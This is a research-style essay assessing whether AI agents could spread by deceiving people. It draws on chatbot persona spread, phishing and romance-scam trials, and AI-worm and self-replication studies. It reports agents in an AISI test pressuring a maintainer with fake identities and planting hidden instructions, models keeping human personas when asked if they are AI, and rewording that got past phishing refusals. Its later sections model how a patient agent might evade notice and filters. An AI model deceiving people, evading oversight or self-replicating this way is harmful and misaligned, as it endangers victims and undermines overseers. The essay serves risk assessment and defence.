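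Another explanation does not involve goals. *Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 essay by Raymond Douglas, argues that a pattern of text is what reproduces, and that the persona is more like a symptom. Text that leads people to share it becomes more common, whatever the persona says about its intentions. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind, or express real distress, and still belong to a pattern that harms its users. The essay predicts that patterns that rely on a long relationship with one user will become fairly harmless, since they depend on that user staying well. Patterns that only require someone to post a manifesto can do more damage.

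Douglas also predicted that, if this view is right, distinct variants should appear within about a year, each suited to its own way of spreading. If the personas still looked alike in late 2026, selection was probably weak. It is now late 2026, and no one seems to have published the comparison. There is already reason to doubt the view, because selection needs differences that pass from one copy to the next, and if a seed mostly triggers what is already in the model, there is little to inherit. Douglas acknowledges that people can also redesign a persona deliberately. One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* had already discussed with GPT-5.2 how to construct personas that insist on give and take.

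In the comments on Lopez's first essay, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested that "misguided altruism" describes the users' behavior better than infection does. Someone who believes a persona's claims that it is conscious, suffering and in need of help has an ordinary moral reason to post on its behalf. Calling this infection is like describing Christianity only as a text that makes its hosts build churches, which leaves out what Christians believe. Lopez agreed that most users acted from altruism and curiosity, but replied that a parasite is still a parasite even if its host is happy to help. She also thought that the chatbots had given users an inflated sense of their own importance, which other commenters suspected the users already had.

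Conversations from people harmed by chatbots offer some support for the appeal to sympathy. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who came to believe that the chatbot was being "tormented". When the user brought articles and friends' accounts that contradicted this, the chatbot dismissed them and said the user was in danger for discovering something others wanted to suppress. The case shows how such a belief can survive contrary evidence, but it does not show that the user spread anything.

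Another objection to the case study was that ChatGPT was only playing a role. One commenter read the opening of the transcript as a creative writing exercise in which the user asked for a character and the chatbot gave him more of whatever he seemed to like. Another noted that the seed came from a community around Robert Grant, a spiritual teacher whose customized chatbot, "The Architect", was human-made. Lopez largely accepted the first commenter's reading. In *How AI Manipulates* and its comments, she argued that a chatbot playing a schemer to someone who believes it will produce the same manipulation as a real schemer. She is right about the harm to the user. But role-play depends on a partner, and it is no reason to expect the chatbot to pursue the persona's aims in other conversations.

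Pollak and colleagues, two psychiatrists and a philosopher of AI, compare the forums to communities that build and inhabit an imaginary world together. People who cultivate tulpas, imagined companions that come to seem independent, need months of practice because they have to imagine both sides of every conversation, whereas a chatbot supplies the other side immediately. On this view, people post to take part, much as fan fiction writers do, and the shared symbols help them find one another.

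These explanations are more compatible than the debate suggests. GPT-4o readily produced the character, some users believed in it or enjoyed the story, and readers shared the posts that moved them. All of this could happen even if the persona had no goals of its own. The word "parasite" describes the harm in some cases. Lopez judged that most cases were harmful, but this is hard to check because she published few details of what users believed, partly to protect them.

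### What happened when OpenAI withdrew the model

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and OpenAI responded to their campaign by restoring the model within days, though only for paying customers and no longer as the default. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that many of the private messages pleading for its return were "clearly written by 4o".

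Lopez saw noticeably less activity from August, although new cases still appeared. By March 2026, about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about spirals, according to CivAI. This is only weak evidence that withdrawing the model mattered. Lopez says the posts written entirely by chatbots had already peaked in June and July, and many people lose interest in an online trend within seven months anyway. The model was also unavailable for only a few days.

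Kirgis and colleagues provide better evidence that the choice of model matters. They had another AI system play a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific ideas, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. Over 14 conversations of 20 turns with each model, GPT-4o showed about three times as much flattery, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice per turn as GPT-5. GPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely pushed back. The simulated user could not be persuaded to post anything, so the study measured the conditions for a persona to take hold but not how it spreads.

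Using a different model can also end a user's belief in a persona. One user quoted by CivAI had believed for six months that an AI might be conscious, until responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged ChatGPT's claims.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, but more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it. A week before the removal, the host of a live interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat (Fortune, 2026). No one seems to have published a count of spiral posts before and after this second withdrawal.

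OpenAI had less control over the personas than Google had over the Google Docs worm. OpenAI could retire the model on which most cases began, but the seeds and spores stayed on Reddit and in people's own files. Lopez found that users had moved personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude. No company can withdraw a model that people have downloaded to their computers. But if most of a persona's character comes from the model, replacing the model is more effective than deleting prompts, because the same seed then produces less of that character.

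The stated purpose of many of the manifestos was to get into the training data of future models. Text can spread this way. Pollak and colleagues give the example of an eye disease that academics invented in 2024 and described in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later cited the disease as real. Lopez recommended that companies remove spiral texts from their training data. The pseudonymous critic suggested training two otherwise identical models, one with those texts and one without, to find out how much of the persona models had learned from the posts.

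## AI systems that deceive people by message

The people who posted ChatGPT's manifestos in 2025 knew what they were sharing. Tricking people is harder, because they have to do something they would refuse to do if they understood it, such as clicking a malicious link, installing a program, entering a password or sending money. Researchers have tested how well AI gets people to click links and, in one small trial, to install an app. They cannot ethically take participants' savings, so evidence on payments comes from real scams.

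In nearly all of this evidence, a person had told the AI to deceive someone. But in July 2026, AI agents being tested tried to deceive a real programmer without being specifically told to.

### Phishing trials up to 2025

In 2023, experts still wrote better phishing emails than AI did. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment from that period with 112 participants. Up to 44 percent of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with up to 79 percent for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques.

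A year later the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25:

| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
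| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

For the AI emails, an agent based on GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the results to write a message about that person's work. Each email cost about four cents. The researchers took 34 minutes per person to do the same job by hand.

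Both the AI and the experts clearly did better than the spam. The trial was too small to show that they were equally good, because with 25 people in a group, a rate of 54 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 35 to 72 percent. Their tasks also differed, since the experts sent their whole group the same invitation to join a research project, while the AI wrote to each person individually. Researching every recipient therefore gave the AI no visible advantage over a single well-chosen invitation. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates, so it is not evidence about newer models despite its later date.

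Click rates were much lower among older people. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Twelve volunteers (11 percent) clicked a link, a rate of only 4.5 percent per email sent. Heiding and Lermen call them "compromised", although they had only opened a link. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show whether using AI made any difference. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email and got several messages within a few days, which probably made them more careful.

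### The largest trial, in 2026

Czybik and colleagues tested all 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of its regular phishing training. They found public information online about 4,010 employees. For most of these people, small open models running on a single graphics card condensed the top five search results into a profile, chose a plausible academic sender and wrote an email. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, using the same sources and spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, a password notice written by people or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

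| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0 percent for the first row because it divides by the number of emails sent. The other rates are per email delivered.)

The researcher did more than twice as well as the AI. With 99 emails, the confidence interval for the researcher's rate is about 17 to 34 percent, so chance does not explain the gap. The generic emails did about equally well regardless of who wrote them, so there is no sign that fluent AI prose persuades people by itself.

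Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization almost triples the click rate. That overstates the effect, because the groups were different. Everyone who got a personalized email had information about them online, while most people who got a generic one did not. A small sample of people with public information also received the generic emails, and they clicked more often than the others:

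| Public information about the recipient | Personalized by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people with public information, the generic emails had an average click rate of about 5.9 percent. AI personalization therefore raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8, not 2.7. This estimate is rough because only about 100 people received each generic email at each level of information. It is close to the factor of 1.5 that Sommestad and Karlzén found for tailored messages.

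The AI did worst against the people it had the most information about. Czybik and colleagues compared the profiles with the emails and found that longer profiles led the models to paraphrase more and stray further from the facts about the recipient. People with a large public profile may also be more careful, although they clicked on the generic emails only slightly less often than others did.

AI is much cheaper. At three cents per email, each click cost about 30 cents, while the researcher spent about 29 minutes on each one. An attacker who wants to trick one particular person would do better with the researcher, but if anyone in an organization will do, the AI would be better because it can write to thousands of people.

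### What the click rates leave out

The Braunschweig rates may be lower than AI would achieve in late 2026, because the university had warned its employees that phishing tests were coming and the models used were far weaker than the best ones now available. In an informal trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the small models had. No comparably large trial has tested whether the strongest current models match a skilled person.

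The trial also measured only clicks, and a click alone does not compromise the recipient. In the workplace data from Braun and colleagues, 9 percent of recipients clicked but only 2 percent supplied data when a site asked for it. If the same proportion held in Braunschweig, where 10.4 percent clicked on the AI's messages, about 2 percent would have supplied data. None of these phishing trials tested whether people would run a program, as ILOVEYOU required.

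The university also let the test emails through its spam filter. This may have mattered less than it seems, because when the researchers tested their emails against the university's full security system, including the filter, it flagged only 1 of 3,949. However, the emails reused a small set of sender names, so an administrator who noticed the campaign could have blocked the rest by name.

A language model may catch more of these emails than an ordinary filter. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious emails were, it flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to rule out frequent false alarms, because a model that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in 20 would still have a 40 percent chance of flagging none of the 18. Attackers can also try their emails on the same models before sending them.

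Some studies ask people what they think of a message instead of watching what they do. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 online participants each rated five emails. They found phishing that AI had written from people's public social media posts less suspicious than real phishing emails and, on average, slightly less suspicious than harmless ones. This is good evidence that the AI's writing does not reveal that an email is phishing. But opinions are weaker evidence than actions, because someone can find an email believable and still ignore it. The same problem affects studies of political persuasion, where people can change their answer to a survey question without giving anything up.

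### A week of conversation

An AI that can answer a recipient's questions may deceive people more effectively than a single email, and it can keep up a friendly conversation for days before asking for anything. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment modeled on romance-baiting, a scam in which a stranger spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text and then steers the victim toward a fake cryptocurrency investment.

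Twenty-two volunteers, mainly from one university's community, each spent a week texting two partners on WhatsApp. They had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for summaries. Both partners followed a plan that was based on scammers' playbooks but left out romance.

Instant, polished replies would have exposed the agent, so the researchers' software split long answers into short messages, added typing errors and waited before replying. The agent went offline at night and started new conversations after long silences. When it forgot a participant's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and the participant accepted this.

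On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46 percent) installed the AI's app and four (18 percent) installed the human's. In a survey afterwards, participants also reported trusting the AI more than the human (p = 0.007). They had sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of their messages, and one called the conversations "almost addictive".

The difference in trust is better supported than the difference in installations. The same 22 people received both requests, so the strength of the evidence on installations depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent if none of them did. The AI recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, and some people may have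 preferred the productivity app.

The human partners were university employees who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their job. A real scammer has months of practice and may face violence for missing a quota. The result is best read as showing that the AI did better than briefly trained people, which does not mean it would do better than professional criminals.

Other features of the trial make its results hard to apply to strangers online. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, mostly for lack of time or interest, and those who stayed may have enjoyed the conversations more than those who left. The daily minimum kept people talking through the first days, when many real targets would have stopped replying. Installing a harmless app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings.

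Nearly half the participants installed software because a machine they took for a friend had asked them to. With only 22 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 65 percent, but even the low end is more than twice the click rate of the AI's emails in Braunschweig. Of these experiments, this one also comes closest to the act that email worms depended on. However, the deception took a week, while ILOVEYOU ran as soon as the recipient double-clicked the attachment.

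### Passing as a person

A few participants suspected that their partner was an AI, usually because it knew so much. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. After the week ended, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. Having a real person to compare it with must also have helped. Scam victims don't have that comparison, and nobody tells them that an AI is involved.

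Asking a correspondent whether it is an AI is not a reliable way to find out. Gressel and colleagues put questions such as "Are you an AI?" to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. Each model had been instructed to keep up a human persona, and in 300 attempts none identified itself as an AI. Newer models may behave differently.

Automatic filters did no better. The researchers generated 250 conversations that imitated the early stages of a romance scam and ran them through three moderation tools, one each from OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI's tool flagged 19 percent of them, but for the wrong reasons, such as classifying a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Meta's tool caught 98 percent of imitation tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands, but the romance conversations contained nothing similar to detect. A romance scam begins with mostly kind and attentive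 small talk, and the request for money comes later.

Criminals also use AI to imitate faces. A victim who has fallen in love by text will eventually want to see the other person, and scam operations used to need a stand-in who resembled the photographs. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers now routinely make short "verification" calls using software that replaces their face with the persona's. The interviews show that scammers find these calls useful but not how often victims notice the fake face, and someone who already wants to believe is easy to fool in a brief call.

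### How criminals use AI

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers and many of them victims of human trafficking. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to suggest replies to scam victims' messages, to translate, and to make drafts sound as if an upper-class professional had written them.

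These workers still ran the conversations themselves. Only a minority of insiders described attempts to automate more of the work, such as generating different opening messages or having one worker handle many chats at once. None reported an AI that ran the whole trust-building stage, and they said this was because forced labor was cheaper than paying for the models. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on making contact and building trust, the tasks that the AI in the experiment had performed. Senior staff handled the final stage, when the victim pays, and did not want to risk automating it.

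The evidence on payments concerns people who use AI as an assistant. Romance scams often take tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars from one victim, but no one has measured how much AI has added to these losses. The researchers found many of their interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the sample was not random.

AI companies' safety training has done little to prevent this use. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but would write the same text when asked for an "email". A fake conference invitation looks like a real one and differs only in the sender's intention. In tests by Heiding and Lermen, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused most often, while each of the other four models complied at least 70 percent of the time with at least one type of request.

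The companies can also look for misuse among their own customers. Anthropic published its third report on this in 2026, covering December 2025 to August 2026. According to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company described nine influence operations in which groups created hundreds of social media accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people, then used them to repeat the same political view over a week. Anthropic selected its most notable cases and can see only what happens on its own service, so the report can't be used to estimate how common such operations are. The number of fake accounts also isn't evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

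In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were using AI agents to search computer systems for known weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys and unprotected interfaces. The warning is therefore not evidence that AI is deceiving more people. The agents were fast, cheap and persistent, but also noisy and therefore easy to detect. The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

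The NCSC considers AI "highly likely" to increase the efficiency and scale of hostile activity, including social engineering, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks*. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals. The cost figures from Braunschweig and the accounts from the scam compounds fit that forecast.

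### Agents that deceived without instructions

The romance agent denied being an AI because the researchers had told it to, and the phishing models wrote what their users requested. An agent that deceived people on its own initiative would be a different problem, because it would not require a human criminal.

The clearest real example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In late July 2026, AISI was measuring how well several models could solve hacking challenges. It had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Some of the agents had been acting against real people and organizations.

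In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The project's maintainer had to approve the change first. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, false online identities were created to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code.

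Scientific American reports that AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (8 percent). Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding systems. Some left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. AISI called the Mythos case the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions.

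The 8 percent is a poor estimate of how often ordinary assistants would do this. AISI had given the agents hacking problems, and neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested. The agents used deception to solve their assigned problem, so the incident is not evidence that they had goals beyond it. They may also have treated the people they contacted as part of the exercise. AISI describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations" in the technical paper quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026).

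The incident is better evidence of what agents may try than of how well they deceive people. AISI said the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm. But the main target was someone whose job is to examine code from strangers before accepting it, and most people do not examine a file from a familiar account that way.

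## What the cases imply for AI agents that could spread by deception

Nobody has documented an AI agent that spread from person to person by deceiving them. The closest evidence comes from the cases below, in which people or AI agents trusted something and helped it spread.

| Case | Who accepted it | What they trusted | What spread | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas Tree EXEC, 1987 | Mainframe users | A greeting from a correspondent | A script | IBM staff trapped the file and deleted the copies |
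| Melissa, 1999 | Office workers | A document from a contact | A macro | Subject-line filters, antivirus updates |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Office workers | A contact's account and a name ending in ".TXT" | A script | Filters and antivirus updates, after many variants |
| Mydoom, 2004 | Email users | A notice of undelivered mail | A program | Blocked attachments and better filters, but never completely |
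| Google Docs worm, 2017 | Gmail users | A contact's invitation and Google's permission screen | A link to an app | Google revoked the app's access |
| Emotet's replies, from 2018 | People who had written to a victim | A conversation they were already having | A trojan | Law enforcement disrupted the botnet |
| SORVEPOTEL, 2025 | WhatsApp users | A file from a contact | A program | Account bans and security software, in part |
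| ChatGPT personas, 2025 | ChatGPT users | A chatbot they had talked to at length | Prompts and manifestos | Nothing completely, though activity fell |
| AgentWorm, 2026 (laboratory) | AI agents | Messages, web pages and add-ons | Instructions in plain text | A sandbox |

The worms stopped mainly because someone filtered out the copies, withdrew a permission or shut down the computers that sent them, not because recipients learned to disbelieve the messages. The personas fit the table least well, because the people who posted them knew what they were sharing.

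### Whether a weak system can do only limited harm

Safety tests often measure what an AI system can do by itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, for example, built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether a model can obtain resources, copy its own weights out of its developer's computers, install itself elsewhere and stay there. The five models they tested managed many of the steps but posed no credible threat of self-replication. It is tempting to conclude that a model with low scores could do little harm if it went wrong. ILOVEYOU suggests an argument against that conclusion:

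1. ILOVEYOU was small and buggy, and it could not reason.
2. It spread around the world because recipients trusted the sender and their software let the script use their address books and mail accounts.
3. An AI agent that can persuade people could use the same trust and permissions, and could also answer questions and change its story.
4. So the harm a failing AI system can do is not limited by its own ability.

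*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites a study estimating that ILOVEYOU took about two weeks of one person's work, while the average malware in the study took about ten months by 2018. De Guzman chose the lure and decided to target victims' contacts, and copycats wrote new subject lines when filters caught the old one. An AI agent might do some of that work itself after its release.

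Permissions mattered more than trust. Only about a quarter of the recipients in Pew's survey opened the file. Federal agencies that used other mail software mostly escaped widespread infection, although their employees presumably trusted colleagues just as much. The Indiana experiment showed in 2005 that people were still trusting.

Whether an agent could use the same route is least certain. Outlook no longer opens attached scripts, so an agent that mailed one would fail however persuasive its message was. It would need permissions that people still grant, such as access to an online account, a logged-in chat session or an AI assistant that reads and sends mail. Worms have already spread through online accounts and chat sessions. They have spread through AI assistants only in laboratories, but more people are connecting assistants to their mail.

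An agent could also look for one person whose approval affects many others. The agent in the AISI incident tried this when it pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. NotPetya, a 2017 worm that destroyed data, shows how much damage can follow when one trusted source of software is compromised. Halstead and Righetti report that Russian attackers compromised an accounting program used by 80 percent of Ukrainian domestic firms, and put the damage at an estimated $10 billion or so. However, those attackers broke in instead of seeking approval, and the maintainer in the AISI incident saw the malicious code and rejected it.

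The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that low ability does not guarantee low harm. The harm is still limited by what the victims' accounts and software are allowed to do, how many people those accounts can reach, and how quickly someone can withdraw that access. Testing the model alone does not measure any of these factors.

### Evidence that the harm stayed limited

The record of deceptive worms is in some ways reassuring. Melissa and ILOVEYOU generated so much mail that administrators noticed them within hours, and most organizations recovered within days. The outbreaks also led to better security. Halstead and Righetti report that Microsoft introduced a mail filter and regular security updates in 2003, and that the updates were explicitly a response to worms. When Microsoft made automatic updates the default for Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date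 software rose from 5 to 90 percent.

The paper also examines a list of 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023. Eleven of these worms spread at least partly by email, the last of them in 2007. The only two attacks on the list since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, used exploits that required no action from the victim. The list includes only worms that some public source had blamed for more than $800 million in damage, and the paper describes those damage estimates as unreliable. Its table also repeats the figure of about 50 million infections for ILOVEYOU, which is probably several times too high. But the decline in email worms on the list agrees with the mail filtering companies' figures.

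A worm that nobody noticed would not appear on such a list. Some of the harm was also irreversible. Sircam's victims could not take back their leaked documents, and the Abendblatt did not recover its pictures.

Luck or the creators' choices also limited the damage in some cases. Bishop thought that ILOVEYOU could have done far more damage with a different payload. WannaCry stopped encrypting new computers after seven hours because a researcher found its accidental kill switch. NotPetya's creators designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it still reached companies elsewhere, including in Russia. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of these two attacks could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. Neither worm needed victims to open or click anything to spread, so the estimate does not apply directly to worms that rely on deception. But a deceptive worm could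 carry an equally destructive payload.

### Whether a patient agent could stay unnoticed

ILOVEYOU was easy to notice because it wrote to everyone in a victim's address book at once. An agent could instead write to a few people from each account, wait between messages and word each one differently. Romance scammers already spend weeks on one victim, and Cloudmark thought the fake Google Docs app might have lasted much longer if the attacker had chosen a few targets.

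Criminals also have a reason to avoid attention. Halstead and Righetti write that Conficker, a worm first seen in 2008, spread so widely that it became "too hot to use" for the Ukrainian group behind it. They know of no criminal group that has released a worm designed to infect and damage as many computers as possible.

However, an agent that writes to fewer people has to persuade more of them. Suppose it contacts five new people from each account it takes over, 60 percent of them have a device it can use, and all the messages arrive. Then

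R = 5 × 0.6 × 1 × *p* = 3*p*,

so the outbreak grows only if more than a third of recipients do what the agent asks. At the 16 percent that the unknown sender achieved in Indiana, R is 0.48 and the outbreak dies out. At the 46 percent who installed the AI's app after a week of conversation, R is about 1.4. At the 72 percent for an apparent friend, it is about 2.2. An AI's skill at persuasion therefore matters most if it is trying to stay quiet. ILOVEYOU could afford to fail with three-quarters of its recipients because it wrote to so many.

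Staying unnoticed also becomes harder as an outbreak grows. If one recipient in 1,000 reports the message, the first report comes, on average, after the agent has used about 200 accounts. By 10,000 accounts, it has written to 50,000 people and there are about 50 reports. If every message uses a different story, nobody may realize that the reports are connected, but a company could still link them if the messages share something such as an app, a web address or a bank account. A patient agent could therefore keep a small campaign hidden for a long time, but it could not reliably hide one that reached millions of people.

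### What AI would change in R

The formula R = *k* × *s* × *d* × *p* helps show which improvements would matter most to an attacker. In the earlier example, each infected account writes to 50 new people, 60 percent of them have a device that can run the worm, and filters stop 95 percent of messages. The table changes one factor at a time.

| What the AI achieves | R, message from a stranger | R, message from an apparent friend |
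|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| It works on every recipient's device (*s* = 1) | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| It finds twice as many new contacts (*k* = 100) | 0.48 | 2.16 |
| It persuades every recipient (*p* = 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| It gets every message past the filter (*d* = 1) | 4.8 | 21.6 |

Even perfect persuasion would raise the opening rate for the friend's message only from 72 to 100 percent, a factor of 1.4. The opening rate for the stranger's message could rise about sixfold, enough to turn a worm that dies out into one that grows. But with the filter in place, the stranger would have to persuade two-thirds of recipients to reach an R of 1. In Braunschweig, AI personalization raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. The same increase would give the stranger's message an opening rate of 29 percent and an R of 0.43.

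The 72 percent is also an unusually high starting point. Persuasion could in principle raise ILOVEYOU's opening rate at most fourfold, and the click rate of the AI's emails in Braunschweig almost tenfold. No trial has come near these limits.

Getting past the filter would multiply R by 20, far more than persuasion could. How much AI would help depends on the type of filter. A filter that looks for a known subject line or for many similar messages fails if an agent writes each message afresh. Better writing would make no difference to one that blocks programs by file type. Some messages already get through. The security system in Braunschweig missed nearly all the test emails, which contained links and no malicious programs. On WhatsApp, encryption prevents any server from reading the message. An attacker can therefore achieve much of the twentyfold increase without AI, by sending links or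 using a chat app.

Defenders can also use AI. If a language model caught 97 percent of malicious messages, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the test by Heiding and colleagues, R for the friend's message would fall from 21.6 to 0.65. It would fall less if attackers first tested their messages on the same model.

AI could probably raise *s* and *k* too, but only *k* has no fixed upper limit. SORVEPOTEL's developers had apparently used AI to make the worm work in more browsers, which raises *s*, but if 60 percent of recipients are already vulnerable, *s* can grow only by a factor of 1.7. An agent could raise *k* by searching for a victim's acquaintances outside the address book. The Indiana researchers did such searches with simple scripts in 2005, so AI would mainly add the ability to write each acquaintance a suitable message, for a few cents per message. Mail and chat companies can still limit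 how many people an account writes to.

R doesn't measure how fast a worm spreads, and long conversations slow it down. With ILOVEYOU's opening rate and no filter, R was about 7.5 in this example, so the seventh round would produce about 1.3 million new infections if enough new recipients remained. Seven rounds take three and a half days at two rounds a day, but seven weeks if every victim first needs a week of conversation. The quiet agent, with an R of 1.4, would need about five months before it was hijacking 1,000 accounts a week.

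An agent could avoid some of this delay by using existing relationships. Emotet's operators did not have to build trust, because they joined conversations between people who already knew each other. An agent with access to a victim's mail could imitate how the victim writes to each person and answer any questions they send back. This may be a more serious use of AI than long conversations with strangers, because it could combine the high response rate of messages from friends with the speed of ordinary email. No trial has measured how well it works.

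### What people would pass on

A victim could help to spread an agent's model, the software around it or its instructions, or could simply hand over passwords or money.

| What the victim passes on | Closest case | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | AI worms that break in, in laboratories | The owner of each computer, or a download site if the copies depend on it |
| A program that calls a hosted model | The Google Docs worm | The company that runs the model |
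| A prompt | The ChatGPT personas, AgentWorm | The model's developer, or the site where people post the prompt |
| Passwords or money | The Indiana experiment, romance scams | Account providers, banks and companies that rent out computers |

**Model weights** are the hardest to pass on without anyone noticing. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up 13 gigabytes, more than a million times the size of ILOVEYOU. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. Models that large have to run in data centers, which makes it easier for their developers to shut them down.

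An attacker would need people to run a model and give it access to their accounts, but would not need to trick them into copying it, because anyone can download smaller open-weight models. The persona users' behavior suggests that some people might help willingly if they thought they were rescuing a conscious being, but nobody has reported a chain of people passing on a model for that reason.

**A program that calls a hosted model** could be about as small as ILOVEYOU. Each copy would depend on a company that could refuse its requests, much as every copy of the Google Docs worm depended on Google. An attacker could prepare for refusals by stealing accounts at several companies, but most of the logins that Emotet's operators stole soon stopped working. To refuse the requests, the company would have to recognize them as malicious, which is hard if they look like ordinary requests for help with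 friendly letters.

**A prompt** is easy to copy, but its effect depends on the recipient's model. OpenAI could weaken the personas by replacing GPT-4o, and a developer can train its models to ignore injected instructions. Neither measure affects a model that someone has already downloaded.

An agent could trick people into giving it passwords or money. It could then use the money to rent a computer and start the next copy there itself, without the victim copying anything. For the number of copies to grow, each would have to get enough money to pay for more than one other before someone shut it down.

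Of the four, passwords and money have the most evidence, because people already give both to strangers and obtaining resources is one of the abilities RepliBench measures. But there is no documented case of an AI carrying out a whole romance scam, including collecting the payment, and using the money to run more copies of itself. Attacks that relied on stolen passwords alone have also spread poorly. In the lateral phishing study by Ho and colleagues, R was well below 1, though the attackers made little use of personal relationships, and an agent that used them might do better.

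### Worms that break in

Recent research on self-copying AI concerns worms that break into computers instead of deceiving people. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype released on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. Over seven days, it copied itself to an average of 62 percent of them. The worm ran an open-weight model on captured machines with suitable graphics cards, and weaker machines sent their prompts to that model, so no AI company could cut the worm off. Patching one flaw would not have stopped it either, because it looked for a new way into each machine.

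In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. They expected the number of copies to grow slowly, doubling every few days, but with no central point at which to stop the spread. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*, quotes their description of such devices as "cheap and typically poorly defended".

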